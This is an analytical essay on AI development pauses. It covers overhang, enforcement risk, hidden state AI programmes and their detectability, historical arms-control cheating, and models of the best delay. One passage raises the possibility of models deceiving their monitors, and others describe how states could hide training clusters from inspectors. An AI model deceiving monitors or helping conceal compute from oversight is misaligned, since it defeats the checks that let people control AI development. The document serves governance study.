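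Heninger suggested several reasons why jumps after a pause are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and talented students move to other fields and may be slow to return. A pause would also reduce demand for AI chips, so manufacturers would have less reason to improve them.

Weaker demand for chips would shrink the overhang, but only to a limited extent. If it cut the yearly improvement in chips from 1.49 times to 1.2 times, the five-year overhang would fall from 1,800 to about 600. That is still worth 2.4 years of ordinary progress, because most of the overhang comes from algorithms. A pause that covered only training might not reduce demand much, since companies also need chips to run their models.

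### What would make a jump possible

Zach Stein-Perlman set out the disagreement more generally in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, also from 2023. He argued that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and they can then largely catch up.

Whether AI companies can catch up after a pause depends on how much they learn from each model they build. If capability depended only on compute and published methods, a company could skip several generations and train the model it would have built without the pause. But experience training one model probably helps a company train another ten times larger. Released models also bring in revenue, attract staff and produce useful data. Stein-Perlman concluded that the outcome would fall somewhere between full catch-up and resuming progress at the old rate, but he did not know where.

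Since then, AI systems have begun to do a good deal of AI research. In 2023 this prospect was mainly a reason to doubt that capabilities would jump, because a pause would deprive researchers of better tools. Now the existing tools may be good enough to keep improving algorithms throughout a pause. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, cites a November report by the evaluation group METR on research inside Anthropic as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away without a slowdown. If so, the threefold rate in the example is probably too low for any pause that lets companies use their best models for research.

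A jump might also start from a more dangerous level now than in 2023. Three years of sudden progress then would have taken a developer from GPT-4 to something still well short of a human researcher. The same gain today could take it past the point where AI systems can design their successors without help. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing models need only further post-training to reach that point.

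### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model shows that a narrow pause may achieve little. The company postponed only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to the passage StanislavKrym quoted, the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Commenters asked whether Anthropic might have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

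In December, the AI Futures Project modelled a scenario in which Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks and carries on with the rest of its research and development. Lifland reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic's staff could still improve algorithms, run experiments and refine existing models during the delay, so the new model would benefit from six more weeks of work when pretraining started.

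By contrast, Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter but recurring wait of 14 days before it uses each new model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this rule to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it throughout the period of rapid progress.

Anthropic recovers about 39 days of the six-week delay, for a net delay of two or three days. Most of this recovery happens during the delay itself, as other work continues, so only a small part remains for January. At 15-fold growth a year, even six weeks of progress multiplies effective compute by only about 1.4, far less than the usual difference between one generation of models and the next.

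The net delay is how much later a capability arrives, and the jump is how much progress developers make at once when the limit ends. A short, narrow pause produces little delay and little jump. In the table, a five-year ban on training alone produces a substantial delay of 2.2 years and a large jump, and a ban that also covers research and chips produces a delay of about 4.5 years and a small jump. Critics of a pause worry most about a long one followed by almost complete catch-up, because it would produce little net delay and still end in a large jump.

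### Why speed after a pause could be harmful

During steady progress, developers train many intermediate models, and testers can look for problems in each one while it is still too weak to do great damage. If a company normally releases a new model for each tenfold increase in effective compute, an 1,800-fold increase would include three releases, about ten months apart. After a pause, the company could skip these and go straight to the most capable system it could train. If models begin to deceive their monitors somewhere in that range, nobody would have seen a milder case first.

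Governments and the public would also have less time to adapt. A hospital or bank can learn to defend itself against slightly better hacking tools each year, but not against several years' improvement in one month. The number of AI systems in use could jump too, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A newly trained model could therefore launch with far more copies running than its predecessor did.

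Defenders of a pause reply that safety researchers can use the time to study existing models, and companies can use it to improve their security. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained during the pause. The disagreement is therefore about how valuable that time is. Stein-Perlman argued that a year of work is worth more when the most dangerous models are close, because researchers can study systems that resemble them.

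The five-year example allows a rough comparison. If the pause covers only training, the world gains five years with present-day models and loses 2.8 years with stronger ones. This trade is good only if a year with the stronger models is worth less than about 1.8 years with today's. If the pause also restricts research, the loss is 1.2 years and the threshold rises to about four years. Someone who thinks alignment research can make little progress without more capable systems could reasonably reject the first pause and accept the second.

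### Lifting the limits gradually

To avoid a jump in capabilities, an authority could raise its limits in steps instead of removing them all at once. Stein-Perlman recommended a rising ceiling for this reason. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a slowdown should be adjustable and take AI slowly through the range of capabilities where work to reduce the risks is most useful. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume in a worse position, and prefers continuous control of the pace.

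The authority would have to set the first limit after a pause far below the old one. If algorithms had become 243 times more efficient, 1/243 of the old number of operations would produce the old level of capability. The authority would have to restart at that level, then test each new model before raising the limit.

Gradual lifting could also take longer than the pause. Suppose the authority lets effective compute grow 15-fold a year, the normal rate before the pause, while chips and algorithms continue to improve at their usual rates. Using up an 1,800-fold overhang would then take about six years. If research restrictions had kept the overhang to 27-fold and stayed in force, it would take less than two. Throughout this period, companies would know how to build much better models than they were allowed to, so they would be unusually tempted to cheat.

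A planned schedule doesn't help if the limits end without warning. A court could strike down a law, a new government could repeal it, or a treaty could collapse and set off a race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls the unused compute that builds up under an international agreement "dry tinder", because it could lead to extremely fast progress once the agreement dissolved. The group worries less about this for domestic limits, which it expects to give the US only about a year before China catches up.

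Allowing training but delaying the use of new models would avoid part of the problem. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed testing period before a company can use a new model internally, and leaves training unrestricted partly to avoid an algorithmic overhang. Testers could then study the stronger model during the wait. But the finished model would itself be an overhang, and the quickest kind to use, since a company that abandoned the rule could start using it the same day.

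## Would a slowdown push AI work into secret and military programmes?

Gradual limits help only if the most dangerous work happens where they apply. Developers could move to a country outside the agreement, work secretly inside a member country, or work for armed forces that the rules exempt. A slowdown could increase the danger if the work that continued was more reckless than the work that stopped.

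### Where the work could go

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but restrained nobody else, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI expects some researchers to move abroad to continue the work. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could greatly help a lagging programme. Governments that stayed out of a pause would tend to be those least worried about AI, so development would shift towards places with weaker safety rules.

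MIRI's proposed ban on research would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad, but denying chips to non-members would probably matter more. MIRI thinks a rogue state with little computing power would need many years of research to make up for the shortage.

A hidden programme inside a member state could be more capable, since the members would include the leading AI countries. But it couldn't invite outside experts to test its models, and an engineer who saw something alarming might have nobody to tell. Its managers would also hurry, because every month would add to the risk of discovery. If they were short of chips, they might turn to more dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors with little supervision.

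Governments might also openly exempt military work from a slowdown. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI in weapons to face severe political obstacles. Negotiators may therefore leave weapons out of an agreement, and a government could then label almost any AI project as defence. Such a project could be very large. Epoch AI calculates in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* that the share of American GDP that went to NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme would be about $244 billion a year today. That would buy more than five million H100s at the chip prices Epoch AI uses.

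Secrecy would keep independent evaluators out of military projects too, and armed forces might want the hacking and weapons skills that companies try to keep out of their products. But a military project might protect its models from theft better than a company would. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what security a national project's data centres and staff would need, how the project would control its AI, and who would command the project.

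### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 while greatly expanding its own biological weapons programme. The programme dated from about 1928, so the ban did not create it, but the ban did give officials a strong reason to hide it. Most of the new work went to Biopreparat, an agency that claimed to do civilian research.

Estimates of the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a peak of 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories and institutes. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* puts Biopreparat alone at 50,000 people in 52 facilities. Alibek's *Biohazard* describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

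Biopreparat also worked on vaccines and medicines, which gave its laboratories a believable reason to exist. Managers told most employees that the work was civilian and others that it was for defence. Only about 30 of the roughly 4,200 staff at Vector, a virus institute, were cleared to know that it was developing weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the programme was even more secret than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Probably only a few members of the military's General Staff knew about it when the expansion began.

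The KGB also told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969 and let journalists watch it destroy its stocks. In August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation its former weapons laboratories, but the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB went on making this claim. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known it was false, but they did not necessarily tell the people below them.

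Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and some biologists used the promise of new weapons to win support for genetic engineering. AI researchers who lost their funding under a ban could likewise promise weapons to their militaries in return for support.

The secrecy made the work more dangerous for people living nearby. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the plant. If a hidden AI project lost control of a model, the people running it would have the same reason to lie, and other developers would not learn from the accident.

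The programme employed tens of thousands of people and had lasted 17 years under the treaty when a defector exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described its work. The American and British governments protested privately the following May, but Soviet officials decided to keep up the concealment, according to Soviet records described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

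### Why a missile ban held better

The same Soviet government complied with a different ban. In 1987 it and the United States agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

Inspection was the most obvious difference between the two treaties, but missiles are also easier to monitor than biological weapons. They need factories, launchers and test flights, many of which satellites can see, whereas a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. There was also less to gain by cheating on the missile treaty. Each country still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few illegal missiles would have changed little, but a secret biological arsenal would have given the Soviets a type of weapon that the Americans no longer had.

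The missile inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile later that decade, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The timing suggests that inspections had helped, although Russia also resented that China remained free to build such missiles. New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, included 18 on-site inspections a year from its start in 2011. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites these inspections as a precedent for AI.

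Giant AI training clusters are hard to hide, like missiles, while research on algorithms is as easy to disguise as work on biological weapons. A ban on giant clusters therefore has a reasonable chance of holding if inspectors can enter the sites, but a ban on the research would be much easier to break.

### How far could a hidden AI project get?

A hidden AI project would need chips, and large numbers already escape official controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. American inspectors would have to find these chips, though the Chinese government may already know where many of them are.

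Next, the project would have to hide its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed it. They take the roughly one million chips that nobody can trace as an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. At half their peak speed, such clusters could do the following:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power needed | FLOP in a year | Multiple of the MIRI draft's 10^24 ban |
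|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 1.6 × 10^26 | 160 |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 megawatts | 1.6 × 10^28 | 16,000 |

Even the smallest could train a model using several times the compute used for GPT-4. The power figures are derived from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. It notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce as much, so a state might not need the public grid. It also estimates that the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, new chips with the same total computing power would need about 32 megawatts after three years.

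A state could also put the cluster on the seabed, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) judges this much harder than hiding it on land. Secretly training AI in a declared data centre would be risky too, because, according to Kimpson and colleagues, power meters could catch most such training within a day.

Exceeding a training limit is much easier than secretly building superintelligence. The AI Futures Project studied the harder task for Plan A, its July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips and raise the limits together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the two governments could track down about 98.5 percent of existing chips. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide between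 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The AI Futures Project expects such a project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and puts its chance of success below 10 percent.

Some readers doubted that the hidden project would need a decade, since in the same scenario an open race would reach superintelligence about a year after the pause began. The forecasters attribute the difference to the hidden project's shortage of chips. In one version it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world has 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, which gives open research 200 times as much compute. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, the hidden team would need 14 years to do one year of open work. If it rose with the cube root, they would need about six. Nobody knows the true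 relationship, and any algorithms that other developers published would speed up the hidden team. Plan A is meant to limit this help by improving AI mainly with more chips, which a hidden team cannot copy.

How advanced AI is when the agreement begins matters at least as much. The forecasters would worry much more about hidden projects if AI had already automated its own research by then. A hidden team could start with a copy of a model that already did most of the research, and might not need long to finish, even with few chips. AI systems are already doing a growing share of this research, so the estimate of more than a decade becomes less reliable the later an agreement begins.

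### Can a pause last if one defection could be decisive?

A government deciding whether to cheat would also consider what it could gain. Game theorists study such choices as repeated games, in which the same players meet many times. Rivals can cooperate in these games without trusting each other, because a rival that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperating later. Suppose the first year of an agreement is worth 1 to a government, and each later year is worth 5 percent less than the one before. All the years together are then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20, so the government will keep the agreement unless it can gain more than 20 by cheating.

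*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum essay, argues that superintelligence would remove this incentive. The first country to build it might be able to stop everyone else from competing, so nobody could punish that country afterwards. Other governments might not notice in time, because forbidden research can look harmless until it succeeds. A government that paused might therefore end up permanently powerless, while one that cheated and got caught would face limited punishment. The essay concludes that no rational government would pause.

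Players can cooperate in a game that is certain to end eventually, as long as another round is usually likely, so the essay overstates part of this argument when it claims that cooperation requires some chance of the game lasting forever. The more serious problem for cooperation is that a cheater could choose when to end the game, and win by doing so.

A commenter also objected that superintelligence might destroy the country that built it. If a government thought its system was as likely to ruin it as to make it dominant, and that ruin would be as bad as dominance would be good, it would expect no net gain from building it. The essayist replied that a pause would then leave the race to the most reckless governments, which worry least about that danger. This is plausible, so an agreement also has to deter governments that expect to win.

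Suppose such a government values dominance at 1,000 and being caught at −50. If s is its chance of finishing before anyone stops it, cheating is worth 1,000s − 50(1 − s). That exceeds the 20 it gets from the agreement when s is above about 7 percent. If others stop the project as soon as they detect it, s depends on how long the work takes and how likely they are to find it each year:

| Years the project needs | 10% yearly chance of detection | 20% | 40% |
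|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 0.6% |

Only a ten-year project with a 40 percent yearly chance of detection has less than a 7 percent chance of staying secret to the end. Slow breakout and early detection can therefore restore the incentive to comply, but an agreement needs both when the prize is this large. The Soviet record shows how weak detection can be without inspections. A programme with an even chance of staying secret for 17 years would face a yearly detection risk of only about 4 percent.

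*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a similar idea from cryptography, in which a cheater who wants to stay hidden is deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, is high enough. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation. AI Futures Project likewise concludes that a hidden project with less than a 10 percent chance of victory would not be worth attempting. That does not follow for every government, because with the values above, even a 9 percent chance would be tempting.

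An agreement that slowed the United States would benefit China even if China complied, and complying would carry no risk of being caught. That benefit therefore gives China little extra reason to cheat, despite one reader's objection that China would gain from a hidden project even if the project failed. It does give Americans a reason to doubt why China signed.

### How an agreement could collapse

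An agreement could also end before anyone gained a decisive advantage. A new government might withdraw, or inspectors might catch a member cheating or wrongly accuse it. *Introducing Plan A* cites two arms control agreements as warnings. Russia suspended New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it in 2018. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent and was closer to a bomb than before the deal.

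An AI agreement could unravel much faster. If the United States announced that it was leaving, China would have to assume that American companies had already prepared their chips and chosen their training methods. China could wait for proof and risk falling behind, or resume development at once, which would convince the Americans that they had been right to hurry. Other countries with large computing clusters would face the same choice. Each government would be tempted to cut safety testing, since it could no longer check whether its rivals were doing any.

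If a slowdown collapsed, there might also be more competitors than before, because a common ceiling lets weaker developers catch up with the leaders. One reader of Plan A worried that dozens of laboratories could then be able to build superintelligence. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan builds up an overhang of compute, or "dry tinder", which these laboratories could also use. A second pause would be harder to negotiate, because each side would blame the other for breaking the first.

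MIRI's draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice and disable its clusters before leaving. The notice might slow this sequence, but a state that left because it feared a rival would have little reason to disable its clusters first. The AI Futures Project expects any agreement to become fragile over time, so under Plan A the two governments would aim to solve the main safety problems within a decade or two.

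## How do analysts write enforcement risk into a model of delay?

Enforcing a slowdown might lead to war, tyranny or a reckless race, but it would also give researchers time to make advanced AI safer. Analysts weigh these against each other using simple models of how long the world should wait before it launches advanced AI. The best-known models leave out the dangers of enforcement, but these can be added with a few extra terms.

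### The basic trade-off

Damon Binder proposed one of the simplest models in 2021, and Bostrom describes it as minimalist. In it, a planner wants to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a good future. Each year of waiting carries a background risk, b, of a catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Launching advanced AI carries a one-off transition risk, which falls as safety research progresses. The model assumes that if the launch goes well, the AI protects humanity from every later danger.

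Suppose that the transition risk starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r. After T years it is p0·exp(−rT), where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. The chance of getting through the wait is exp(−bT), so the chance of success is:

exp(−bT) × (1 − p0·exp(−rT))

The best launch date depends on what more waiting would gain and lose. If the present transition risk is q, another year of research lowers it by about r × q. During that year, a catastrophe happens with probability b and destroys the 1 − q chance of success that an immediate launch would have had. Waiting therefore helps as long as r × q is larger than b × (1 − q), and the planner should launch when q has fallen to b/(b + r), where the two are equal.

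Suppose the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate of 0.10 a year, while the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. At first, another year of research raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points by reducing transition risk, and lowers it by less than 0.1 of a point through background risk. After 30 years, the transition risk is down to 1 percent, and the gain and loss from another year are both about 0.1 of a point. The planner therefore launches after about 30 years, with a 96 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent for launching at once.

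The starting risk affects how long the planner waits but not the level of risk at which they launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the planner would wait about 39 years and still launch when the risk reached 1 percent.

### Adding three terms for enforcement

Binder's model assumes that the planner can wait without having to make anyone else wait. The following extension, made here for illustration, drops that assumption. It adds a yearly enforcement hazard e, a one-off risk c when the slowdown begins, and a factor k by which the slowdown multiplies the transition risk at launch. The chance of success becomes:

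(1 − c) × exp(−(b + e)T) × (1 − k·p0·exp(−rT))

A planner who launches at once avoids all three and still has an 80 percent chance of success. The dangers of a slowdown fit the terms roughly as follows:

| Term | When the danger arises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| e | Every year the slowdown lasts | An attack on a suspected data centre; a crisis after a false alarm; surveillance that leads to permanent tyranny; a hidden project that loses control of its AI |
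| c | When the limits are imposed | War with a country that refuses to join; a confrontation over a sudden cut in chip supplies; a rush to finish before the limits take effect |
| k | When development resumes | A jump in capability from an overhang; a race among more competitors; a launch by a less careful military project |

Some of these dangers need a separate calculation before they can go into the formula. A hidden project, for example, causes a catastrophe only if it builds advanced AI and the launch then goes badly. If it has a 1 percent chance of launching each year, and a launch has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, it adds 0.4 percentage points to e. The formula leaves out the other 60 percent of hidden launches, which would end the slowdown without a catastrophe, though perhaps with one government dominating the rest.

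A permanent slowdown also belongs in e. In this model, any constant background risk eventually destroys a world that never launches, so even a peaceful permanent ban counts as a failure.

### How enforcement changes the best wait

The yearly enforcement hazard e adds to the yearly background risk b, so the planner should now launch when the transition risk falls to (b + e)/(b + e + r), where r is the yearly rate at which the transition risk declines. If e is 0.4 percent, the total yearly risk rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the planner should launch at a transition risk of nearly 5 percent instead of 1 percent. The best wait falls from 30 years to 14, and the chance of success falls from 96 percent to 89 percent.

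About half of the remaining 11 percent risk of failure comes from enforcement, most of the rest from the launch, and a little from background risk. A planner who ignored enforcement risk and waited the full 30 years would succeed only 85 percent of the time. That is still better than launching at once, but the last 16 years would lower the chance of success.

If the slowdown also creates an overhang that makes the launch 1.5 times as risky, research has to bring the risk down from 30 percent instead of 20 to reach the same acceptable level at launch. The best wait rises to 18 years, and the chance of success falls to 87 percent. An overhang of a fixed size is therefore a reason for a longer slowdown or none at all, whereas a yearly hazard is a reason for a shorter one.

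| Assumptions | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | None | 80% |
| Slowdown with no enforcement hazard | 30 years | 96% |
| e = 0.4% a year | 14 years | 89% |
| e = 0.4% a year, k = 1.5 | 18 years | 87% |
| e = 0.4% a year, k = 1.5, c = 5% | 18 years | 83% |
| e = 0.4% a year, c = 10% | 14 years | 80% |

The one-off risk affects whether to start a slowdown but not how long it should last, because the planner has already taken that risk by the time the wait begins. With a yearly hazard of 0.4 percent and no overhang, a one-off risk of just under 10 percent cancels the whole gain from slowing down. A planner who expected an ultimatum over the first inspections to carry that much risk should launch at once, however safe the later years would be.

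An overhang is especially bad for short pauses. With k = 1.5, launching after a one-year pause would carry a 27 percent transition risk, up from 20 percent at the start. The pause would have to last a little over five years to give a better chance of success than no pause. This overstates the risk of short pauses because it assumes that the whole overhang exists from the first day, when in reality it would build up gradually.

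If the overhang keeps growing, however, long pauses can also be worse than launching at once. Suppose k rises at a constant rate, reaching 1.5 after five years and continuing to rise after that. This growth cancels about four fifths of the progress in safety, so the transition risk falls by only 1.9 percent a year instead of about 10. With e at 0.4 percent, no wait would be better than launching at once. Nobody has measured how k changes over time, which could determine whether a long pause is worthwhile.

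### When is any wait worthwhile?

With no one-off risk and no overhang, a simple rule shows whether a slowdown should begin at all. Waiting must help in the first year, when the transition risk is still p0. Putting p0 into the earlier comparison gives the condition:

b + e < r × p0/(1 − p0)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.10 × 0.20/0.80, or 2.5 percent a year. Background risk accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that, so enforcement can add at most 2.4 percentage points a year before the planner should launch at once. If waiting the first year isn't worthwhile, waiting longer isn't either, because research has less transition risk left to remove each year.

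The limit depends heavily on how dangerous an immediate launch would be and how quickly research makes it safer:

| Transition risk now | r = 0.02 a year | r = 0.10 a year | r = 0.30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 30% |

Much of the disagreement about enforcement is probably about which part of this table describes the world. Someone who thinks an immediate launch has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that research is progressing rapidly, can accept a large risk from enforcement, but someone who puts the transition risk at 5 percent and expects slow progress should reject a slowdown that adds even 0.1 percent a year. They could agree about the chance of a war over inspections and still disagree about the treaty.

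An overhang lowers the limit. If k is 1.5, the example's limit for b + e falls from 2.5 percent a year to about 1.1 percent. To be worth starting, a slowdown would then have to carry less than half the annual risk that would be acceptable without an overhang.

### A hazard that grows during the pause

There are good reasons to expect the hazard e to rise over time, although a constant e is convenient. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic model of a pause between two countries, shows one way this could happen. Compute keeps growing while both sides comply, so a country that cheats could reach and pass the frozen frontier sooner, even if its AI starts no closer to the frontier than before. Each side then needs more monitoring to deter the other. Monitoring costs money, which limits how much the two will accept, so the agreement can become unsustainable before the weaker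 country has caught up. The two countries reach that limit sooner when they are more alike.

In the extended formula, this would make e rise over time, either because cheating becomes more likely or because monitoring becomes more intrusive. If e starts at 0.4 percent and doubles every five years, the best wait falls from 14 years to about 7, and the chance of success falls from 89 to 85 percent. The total yearly risk would reach 1.1 percent by the time of the launch, which would make the slowdown too dangerous to continue even though it was safe enough to begin.

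### Counting the lives of people now alive

Bostrom's model measures outcomes by the remaining life expectancy of people alive today, instead of humanity's chance of survival. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people now die every day, and the average person has around 40 years left. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent.

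Waiting for safer AI is a third possibility. Let m0 be the present yearly death rate, 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and m1 the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent. The expected number of remaining years, if the launch comes after t years, is:

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0·t))/m0 + exp(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·exp(−rt))/m1

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance that a person survives until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. E(t) is highest at:

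t* = (1/r) × ln(p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If this gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

The formula usually gives much shorter waits than Binder's, because people face a 2.5 percent yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, which is 25 times the background risk in the earlier example. Bostrom finds that the best wait is about eight months if the transition risk is 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Whether to count humanity's survival or the lives of existing people is a moral choice, and it can affect the best wait more than any detail of enforcement.

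An enforcement catastrophe that killed everyone would enter the formula as an addition to the death rate before launch, so m0 becomes m0 + e. If it killed only a tenth of the population, the addition would be e/10. A one-off risk of killing everyone would multiply the whole expectation by 1 − c. With research cutting the transition risk by a tenth each year, the results are:

| Transition risk now | Best wait with no enforcement hazard | Best wait with e = 0.4% a year | One-off risk that cancels the gain when e = 0 |
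|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | None | Less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 8.2 years | 23% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 12.7 years | 66% |

In the first row, almost any danger from starting the slowdown would outweigh the benefit of delay, because waiting eight months adds less than one year to an expectation of 1,120 years. In the other rows, a yearly enforcement hazard matters little because it adds only 0.4 percentage points to a death rate that is already 2.5 percent. In Binder's model, the same hazard made the yearly risk five times as high.

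Bostrom's paper also has a version of the model in which the death rate changes once AGI is available but before anyone deploys it. He says the rate could rise because of new biological weapons, swarms of drones or war, among other reasons. Analysts could add an enforcement hazard to the same death rate. When he doubles the rate to 5 percent a year, the best pauses become only slightly shorter. But he does not treat that change as a result of the pause. He also lists secret work, overhang and accusations of cheating as ways a pause could backfire, but leaves them out of the equations.

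Another version lets the rate of safety progress vary. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after AGI becomes available, when they can test the real system, and then to run out of easy improvements. Combining one of his schedules with the break-even rule for humanity's survival shows how much yearly risk a pause could justify at each stage, if the transition risk is 20 percent when AGI arrives:

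| Stage after AGI becomes available | Yearly cut in transition risk | Highest b + e that justifies waiting at the start of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 30% a year |
| Next year | 25% | 4.7% a year |
| Next five years | 5% | 0.6% a year |
| Afterwards | 2% | 0.2% a year |

If Bostrom is right about the schedule, even quite dangerous enforcement could be worthwhile for the first few months. After about 16 months, enforcement would have to be far safer to justify continuing it. This supports a short pause at a late stage, though a government might need years to build the inspection system such a pause would rely on.

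### War and overhang outside the arithmetic

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compared the same two kinds of risk but assumed steadier progress in safety. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by one percentage point. On those guesses, the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

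Risks that build up steadily, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, came to about 0.003 percent a year, roughly 300 times less than the yearly gain from research. McAleese wrote that if those were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. McAleese was more worried about new technologies such as engineered viruses, and used estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the risk from them at about 8 percent over the century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly, 8 percent a century is about 0.08 percent a year, close to b in the first example.

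McAleese discusses war and overhang separately, under "other factors", and gives no numbers for them. McAleese thinks that a war between great powers might not itself destroy humanity, but would make cooperation harder and encourage governments to develop AI recklessly. An overhang of cheap hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including small ones that could not afford safety teams. McAleese warns that slowing AI could do net harm if it produced such an overhang.

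But it treats war mainly as an obstacle to a slowdown, and hardly considers that enforcing one might cause a war. In the extended formula, a war that disrupted safety research would lower r, a reckless race would raise k, and only a war that was itself the catastrophe would count towards e. A small e could therefore understate the danger of a conflict that humanity survived.

Adding an enforcement risk of e = 0.4 percent a year to McAleese's figures would not change the best launch date. The planner would still wait the full 50 years, because each year of research removes a full percentage point of risk, while waiting adds only about half a percent. But the chance of success would fall from 96 percent to 78.

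### A newer model with growing compute

AI is likely to become more dangerous in stages, but the models so far treat the launch as a single event. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that improves its AI from a system that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Each month a system is in use adds risk, as does each step to a stronger system. A pause stops the steps, but using the existing system still adds risk.

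Gan's rule is that another month of delay helps when m × A is greater than w, where A is the total danger still ahead, m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces it, and w is the danger from the existing system during that month. The rule assumes that the company later resumes the same path. Its numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed, which corresponds to 1.386 units of danger. At the start, a month of delay removes about 0.119 units and adds 0.002.

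Enforcement hazard would add to w. The first month of delay would be a mistake only if enforcement created at least an 11 percent chance of catastrophe in that month. This threshold assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance were 5 percent, the threshold would be about 0.4 percent a month. Late in development, by about month 16, delay does harm even without enforcement hazard, because the existing system is so dangerous and so little development remains.

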